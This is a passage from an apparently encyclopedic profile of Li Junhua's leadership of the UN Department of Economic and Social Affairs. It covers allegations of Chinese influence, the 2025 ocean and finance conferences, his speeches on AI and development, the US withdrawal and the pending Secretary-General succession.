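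The critics cite speeches, money and projects linked to the Belt and Road. In 2017 Wu called the initiative "one of the most important international development cooperation initiatives in recent years", and Liu later praised it as furthering the purposes of the UN Charter. China funded the UN Peace and Development Trust Fund, pledging in 2016 to give it $200 million over ten years. The International Service for Human Rights counted at least seven projects with an explicit Belt and Road link that the fund had supported by 2021, some of which DESA carried out. One product was a 2017 paper on helping countries to build the Belt and Road "towards the Sustainable Development Goals", which Hong Pingfan, a senior DESA official, prepared for China's first Belt and Road summit in Beijing.

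Four of the five members of the fund's steering committee, including Liu, were current or former Chinese officials. The fifth, Guterres's chief of staff, chaired the committee in 2021.

The speeches prove little, because UN leaders of other nationalities said similar things. In 2018 Henrietta Fore, the American head of UNICEF, offered her organisation as a "critical partner". Guterres told the 2019 Belt and Road summit that the world would benefit from an initiative that accelerated progress on the SDGs. Baumann and colleagues found that 31 of the 36 bodies in the UN's development group had visibly engaged with the initiative in some way, and most of them had no Chinese leader.

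The fund is a more serious matter because it went beyond the earmarked grants that Western donors routinely use to buy influence over UN bodies' work. One country supplied all the money, its present and former officials dominated the committee that chose the projects, and one of them, Liu, ran a department that received some of the funds. Even if every project was useful, he had an obvious conflict of interest.

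A UN transport conference in Beijing in October 2021, also in Liu's time, caused the sharpest dispute. Diplomats told Baumann and colleagues that the organisers did not publish the list of speakers beforehand, and that technical faults interrupted critical speeches, including one by an Indian delegate who had begun to criticise the Belt and Road. China then published a "Beijing Statement" that governments had not negotiated. Western states and the EU protested in a letter to Guterres, and the UN had not officially issued the statement by the time of the 2022 study. Baumann and colleagues concluded that China appeared to have used both its position as host and its leadership of DESA. The interruptions could have been accidental, but the statement did bypass the usual procedure.

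Another complaint concerns the treatment of Taiwan. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR) says that Taiwanese organisations could attend UN conferences in the 1990s but lost that access in 2007, when Sha took over DESA. The same briefing reports that access later improved and then worsened again with relations between Beijing and Taipei. Chinese nationals led the department throughout, which weakens the link between its leadership and the loss of access. DESA advises organisations seeking UN accreditation to write "Taiwan, Province of China", but a committee of governments that includes China holds up applications over the wording. ISHR counted 49 applications held up for this reason in 2019.

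### The replies and the more measured findings

China publicly defends the Belt and Road Initiative by saying that it supports the 2030 Agenda, as its diplomat Ma Zhaoxu did at the High-level Political Forum in 2019. Guterres said that Belt and Road projects should be "anchored in the 2030 Agenda". Both statements defend cooperation with the programme but do not address whether the head of DESA acts impartially.

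Article 100 of the Charter addresses impartiality by barring officials from taking instructions and committing governments not to try to influence them. But Wu's interview shows that an official can recite the rule and then disregard its spirit. The rule also leaves a wide grey area. Without any instruction from home, a Chinese official may sincerely believe that Chinese methods of reducing poverty deserve wider use, just as an American may favour American ones.

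To find out what happens in practice, Baumann and colleagues held 40 interviews with UN staff, diplomats and experts between December 2021 and July 2022. They also searched UN resolutions and reports for phrases associated with Beijing, such as "win-win cooperation". They heard that successive Chinese heads had pressed DESA and its staff to promote the Belt and Road and other Chinese projects, but could not establish how far this had worked. The department had made no major push for Chinese phrases. No one reported that DESA had improperly tried to restrict governments' decisions in the New York negotiations. Interviewees saw no particular leaning towards Chinese policies apart from an interest in big data, although Western governments often thought the department favoured developing countries.

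The study also reports that Liu surrounded himself with trusted Chinese colleagues and, according to diplomats, once went to a Communist Party congress instead of a major conference that DESA had organised. He and his predecessor apparently stalled an overdue reform of the department. Yet Liu seems to have had limited ability or desire to impose decisions on DESA's divisions. These findings need some caution because the interviews were anonymous and the researchers found it almost impossible to get DESA staff to talk. The department may have more to hide than the study could uncover, or its staff may simply have been nervous about a politically charged subject.

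None of this evidence concerns Li's conduct at the UN. Schaefer wrote in 2019 and the human rights group in 2021, and the interviews for the German study ended the month before Li took office. The study mentions him only to say that he succeeded Liu after a distinguished career in China's Foreign Ministry. Li himself promoted the Belt and Road in 2020, but he was then China's ambassador and doing so was part of his job.

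Schaefer argues that UN officials act independently when they are confident that their own government will not punish them, and that Chinese nationals cannot have that confidence. He cites Meng Hongwei, the president of Interpol, whom China arrested in 2018 and accused of abuse of power and of disobeying the Communist Party. This is a good reason to watch any Chinese official at the UN closely, especially one with 37 years in the Foreign Ministry, but only evidence from Li's own decisions could show that he has given in to pressure.

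The trust fund is one place to look for it. China has extended the fund to 2030. If Liu's seat on the steering committee came with the office, Li inherited the same conflict of interest.

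## Work as head of DESA, 2022 to December 2026

### The ocean and finance conferences of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Li was secretary-general of two large UN conferences, one on the ocean and the other on paying for development. A conference secretary-general is the UN official in charge of organising the event, which includes working with the host countries, overseeing the programme and background papers, and speaking for the event in public. Member states negotiate the text. The ambassadors of Australia and Cabo Verde led the talks on the ocean declaration, and Li thanked them in his opening speech, the United Nations' *Remarks at the Opening Ceremony of the 2025 UN Ocean Conference (UNOC3)* (2025). Four ambassadors led the talks for the finance conference, and Li credited them with the outcome when the preparatory talks ended, in the United Nations' *Closing Remarks at Closing session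 of the Fourth Preparatory Committee*.

France and Costa Rica hosted the ocean conference in Nice from 9 to 13 June. More than 170 countries adopted a political declaration, according to the United Nations' *Nice Ocean Action Plan signals political will for global action* (2025). In the declaration, which is not legally binding, they promised to expand marine protected areas, cut carbon emissions from shipping, fight pollution and raise money for vulnerable islands and coasts.

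Governments and organisations also made voluntary commitments. The European Commission announced €1 billion for ocean conservation, science and sustainable fishing, and French Polynesia pledged to protect its entire maritime zone of about five million square kilometres. Li told the opening session that DESA, which keeps the register of commitments but cannot enforce them, had registered more than 2,000. The United Nations' *UN ocean summit in Nice closes with wave of commitments* (2025) reported over 800 since the previous conference in 2022, so Li's total probably includes older ones.

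Li spoke mainly about funding and follow-through. He said that the ocean goal was among the least funded of the SDGs, that oceans received less than 1 per cent of climate finance, and that both public and private funding would have to grow. At the close he told reporters that the real test was "what we do next". The meeting had mostly produced promises. Costa Rica's president and others had wanted a moratorium on deep-sea mining in international waters, but the declaration did not include one. The United States sent no senior delegation.

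The most concrete progress was on a separate treaty protecting marine life on the high seas. Nineteen states ratified it around the conference, bringing the total to 50 of the 60 needed for it to take effect. It passed 60 in September and came into force in January 2026. The UN's legal office had supported the treaty negotiations, so DESA's contribution was organising a conference that governments could use as a deadline.

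The finance conference met in Seville from 30 June to 3 July. It was the fourth in a series that began in Monterrey, Mexico, in 2002. Li noted in the United Nations' *Remarks at FFD4 Flag Lowering Ceremony* that governments had adopted the Sevilla Commitment by consensus. The United States, however, had left the negotiations two weeks before the conference. The three main parts of the text cover more investment in the SDGs, measures against unsustainable debt, and a greater say for developing countries in global financial decisions.

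Smaller groups of countries and institutions also launched more than 100 initiatives, which Global Issues' *With sustainable development under threat, Sevilla summit rekindles hope and unity* (2025) summarised. Spain and the World Bank agreed to lead a centre for debt swaps, in which a creditor cancels debt and the borrower spends the money on development instead. Italy said it would convert €230 million of African debt this way. Another group of countries and development banks promised to suspend repayments during crises. Civil society groups complained that they had little access to the official discussions, and the UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, promised to push for more access.

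On 9 June 2025, the day the Nice conference opened, Li argued in an article, *In Sevilla, we can deliver a game changer for development finance*, that the main cause of the "development crisis" was a lack of long-term financing and investment. Three weeks later, in his *Opening Remarks at 4th International Conference on Financing for Development*, he said that aid was stagnant or falling and that many low-income countries spent more than 20 per cent of public revenue on foreign debt payments. He also put developing countries' financing needs for the SDGs at over $4.2 trillion a year. In his article he had given a similar figure, more than $4 trillion, for the gap between needs and available money, which is what the UN normally uses the figure to mean.

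At a side event on 1 July, he argued that spending on education, health, housing and social protection makes economies more productive, an argument aimed at finance ministries that treat such spending only as a cost. He promised that DESA would track progress on the Commitment and help countries carry it out. In Geneva in October, he announced the launch of the Sevilla Forum on Debt, where countries can compare how they manage and restructure their debt.

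### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum is a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss internet policy without making binding decisions. An advisory group with members from each of these sectors plans the programme. DESA runs the forum's small Geneva secretariat and manages the voluntary contributions that fund it. Li therefore administers the forum and is one of its public representatives, but he has little power over what participants conclude.

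In June 2025, Li opened and closed the twentieth Internet Governance Forum in Lillestrøm, Norway. In the United Nations' *Closing Remarks at Closing Session of the 20th Internet Governance Forum*, he said the Norwegian government had prepared it in under six months, faster than any earlier host.

The forum's future was uncertain. Governments had created it at the World Summit on the Information Society, a two-part UN meeting on digital development held in 2003 and 2005, and in 2015 the General Assembly had extended its mandate for ten years. Li said in *Remarks at Reception at the 20th Internet Governance Forum* (2025) that he expected the Assembly's twenty-year review of the summit to give "greater clarity" on the mandate that December.

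The Assembly held the review on 16 and 17 December 2025 and made the forum permanent. It adopted the outcome by consensus despite disagreements over procedure and substance, and set the next review for 2035, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, a record of the debate. Delegates disagreed over how far states should share internet governance with companies and civil society. The outcome became part of resolution 80/173, according to *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-Level Meeting on WSIS+20* by IISD, a Canadian-based research institute that follows UN negotiations. DESA no longer has to prepare for the forum's possible closure every ten years, but the forum depends on donations and can still run short of money.

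China has traditionally wanted governments to lead internet policy. As a UN official, Li praised the forum's "multistakeholder" model, in which other groups take part alongside governments. This is some evidence that he has adopted the UN's position in public, but it is not strong evidence of independence, since praising the forum is part of his job of running it.

### What Li has said about AI

Li's early comments on AI were brief. In November 2023, in a video message to a forum on China's Global Development Initiative, he said that generative AI posed "new regulatory challenges" while promising to "open new frontiers". The United Nations' *Opening Session of Global Development Initiative Digital Cooperation Forum* (2023) also reports that he called China one of the front runners in digital public services, citing its high rank in a DESA survey.

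On 30 October 2024, Li spoke in a video message to a symposium that DESA organised with South Korea's interior ministry and the city of Incheon. According to the United Nations' *High-Level Session of the 8th Regional Symposium*, he named data privacy and biased algorithms as problems and asked for safeguards for individual rights. He also said that the growing use of AI was widening the gap between the poorest countries and the rest.

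Three weeks later Li sent a video message to the World Internet Conference, an annual meeting in Wuzhen, China, that the Chinese government founded in 2014. He said that only a "people-centred approach" could realise AI's potential (United Nations, *2024 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit*, 2024). He said more about the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members had adopted that September, and invited the audience to the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh.

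Li spoke about AI in education at the Riyadh forum's youth summit on 15 December 2024. He described existing uses, such as a French system that turns digital information into touch for visually impaired students, and Moroccan efforts to reduce learning disparities in rural areas. But he said in *IGF 2024 Global Youth Summit* (2024) that more than 2.6 billion people had no internet connection, and that the world lacked robust governance frameworks to ensure that AI "respects human rights, and is both safe and secure". He did not specify what dangers he meant by "safe". He proposed addressing these problems through the Compact's programme of training and wider access to open AI models and data.

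By September 2025 Li was more enthusiastic about AI. At the next symposium in the series, he called it the "catalyst for change" that the SDGs needed. He added in *High-Level Session of the 9th Regional Symposium* (2025) that technology "must serve humanity, not the other way around". He pointed to two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as the means of guiding it.

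Li addressed the Wuzhen summit again by video on 6 November 2025. In *Opening Ceremony 2025 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit* (Li, 2025), he discussed digital technologies in general and did not mention AI. He warned of unreliable information and more sophisticated cyberattacks, but called the digital divide the most critical problem. He still put the number of people offline at 2.6 billion. Six weeks later, speakers at the General Assembly's review put the number without meaningful access at 2.2 billion.

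The May 2026 workshop covered AI and digital government for officials and others from Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Three weeks earlier, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, had announced that DESA would hold it in Zhejiang with the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, a group of countries led by China and Zambia (Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). Li, who did not travel to Zhejiang, thanked the Chinese government, the province and Zhejiang University for their support in a video message on 25 May (United Nations, *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*).

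He said that training in AI was "no longer optional" for developing countries, because the benefits of AI might otherwise go to a few. As evidence he cited DESA's 2024 survey of digital government, which found that very few countries had rules for the ethical and responsible use of AI in public administration. The survey was by then two years old, a long time in this field.

His most recent known statement on the subject is a video message of 6 September 2026 to a conference in Beijing on big data and the SDGs (United Nations, *Opening Remarks at 6th International Forum on Big Data*). He thanked the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a Chinese big-data research centre with which DESA had signed a cooperation agreement in November 2024. He also made a practical point missing from his earlier speeches, that AI and satellite data should complement official statistics and not replace them, especially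 in countries with little data or few staff. A government that let its statistical office decline because a model could produce estimates would lose the means of checking those estimates.

Li has consistently treated AI as a means of reaching the SDGs and unequal access as its main danger. His usual remedies are training, better public institutions and cooperation through the UN. He has mentioned bias, privacy, security and human rights, but seldom at length. In these eight speeches and messages, from 2023 to 2026, he did not discuss catastrophic risk from AI or humans losing control of it. His remark that technology must serve humanity is too general to count as discussing either. No other statement by him on these two subjects has been found, though he may have raised them at other digital events where he spoke. DESA works on development, which explains much of his emphasis, but an adviser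 to the Secretary-General on economic and social affairs could reasonably address such risks too.

Five of the eight were for events in China or tied to a Chinese initiative. The messages to these audiences fit Beijing's policy, since Fu also wanted open technology, more training and a larger role for the global South, and warned against AI becoming a game for rich countries. But most developing countries want the same things, and Li took his language on open models from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had agreed. He also did not always avoid human rights in front of Chinese audiences. He mentioned "safeguarding rights online" at Wuzhen in 2024, but left rights out of his message to the September 2025 symposium. The cooperation agreement and the Zhejiang workshop are better evidence of close working ties with Chinese institutions than his wording is, though they do not show that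 he favoured those institutions over others.

### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US departments and agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them in the UN system. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists DESA first among the UN bodies. On 8 January Li presented DESA's yearly forecast for the world economy in New York.

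DESA has no members, so a country cannot formally leave it. Trump therefore defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". Carrying out the order also depends on whether money from Congress is available.

Washington can easily stop voluntary grants to DESA and keep American experts away from the department's workshops, but withholding DESA's share of the regular budget is harder. Member states pay compulsory contributions into a single budget for the whole organisation and have no right to deduct money for departments they dislike. Guterres responded that these payments "are a legal obligation under the UN Charter", including for the United States, as IISD (2026) reported. The UN would count any deduction as a debt, and a country that owes two years' contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly.

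The United States' share of the UN regular budget is 22 per cent, which is notionally about $19 million of DESA's roughly $86 million for 2026. If the United States withholds that sum, the cash shortage falls on the UN as a whole, not automatically on Li's department.

Trump's order also omits the General Assembly and ECOSOC itself, although it lists some of ECOSOC's regional commissions, so American diplomats can still attend and vote in the main meetings that DESA supports. They had already voted against some of the results of those meetings, including the July 2025 declaration on the SDGs.

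It is unclear how much money or cooperation DESA has lost because of the order. The deep cuts to DESA's 2026 budget came before the order, so they do not measure its effect.

### Sharing data and merging reports

Under the UN80 Initiative, which Guterres launched in March 2025, DESA also has to share more of its work with other UN bodies. In April 2026 Li presented two of the initiative's projects to member states.

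The first, on 6 April, was the UN System Data Commons. UN agencies have long published statistics on separate websites and in different formats, so anyone comparing school attendance with child health, for example, must first find the figures and make them comparable. A shared system would let users search and combine data from across the UN. According to IISD, Li spoke about making the data easier to use and more compatible, and UNICEF head Catherine Russell outlined a joint programme to keep the system going. The project suits DESA, which already does statistical work.

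On 29 April Li presented the Joint Knowledge Hubs, groups in which UN bodies pool their expertise on a common subject. He told delegates that the hubs would "reduce duplication" and make the UN's knowledge easier for governments to obtain. The acting head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, said those under development would cover trade and regional integration, productive transformation and strategic foresight. The hubs were then in a pilot phase, and UN News' *UN80 Initiative* gave September 2026 as the deadline for getting them fully working. It is not clear whether they met it.

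In October 2025, Guterres described the most tangible change for DESA, a single report that would replace DESA's and UNCTAD's separate reports on global development (IISD, 2025). DESA's is probably *World Economic Situation and Prospects*. If so, the merger had not taken effect by January 2026, when Li presented that forecast.

There is a strong cost argument for merging the reports, because two teams of UN economists cover much of the same ground and DESA has lost about a fifth of its regular-budget posts. But governments would lose a second opinion, since UNCTAD has traditionally been more critical of financial markets and the rules of world trade. Li or his successor would also have to agree the main message with another organisation, whereas the head of DESA now has more freedom in this kind of publication than in any other.

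### An undecided succession

Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor has not yet been chosen. The Security Council must recommend a candidate to the General Assembly, with at least nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. It first tests support in secret straw polls, and the tenth, on 30 November, was again inconclusive.

According to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the head of UNCTAD, led with 11 votes to encourage her candidacy and four to discourage it, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes in favour and five against, but only one permanent member opposed her. An Associated Press report of 4 December, ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*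 (2026), said the Council still had no agreement and diplomats were focusing on these two candidates.

The UN Charter has no provision for a vacancy in the office of Secretary-General. The Associated Press reported that some diplomats have speculated that an Under-Secretary-General could act as caretaker, but it named no candidates. Li holds that rank but is an unlikely choice because he is Chinese, and by convention nationals of the Security Council's permanent members do not lead the UN.

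The delay matters to Li because the Secretary-General decides who runs DESA. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, told Reuters that the organisation could not make senior appointments without a Secretary-General (The Straits Times, *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls*, 2026). If that is right, a vacancy could keep Li in place for a time because no one would have the authority to replace him.

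There is no known public announcement about extending or ending Li's contract. DESA's last four changes of leadership all came in the first year of a Secretary-General's five-year term. If that pattern holds, Li would leave in 2027, and China would probably expect to propose his successor.
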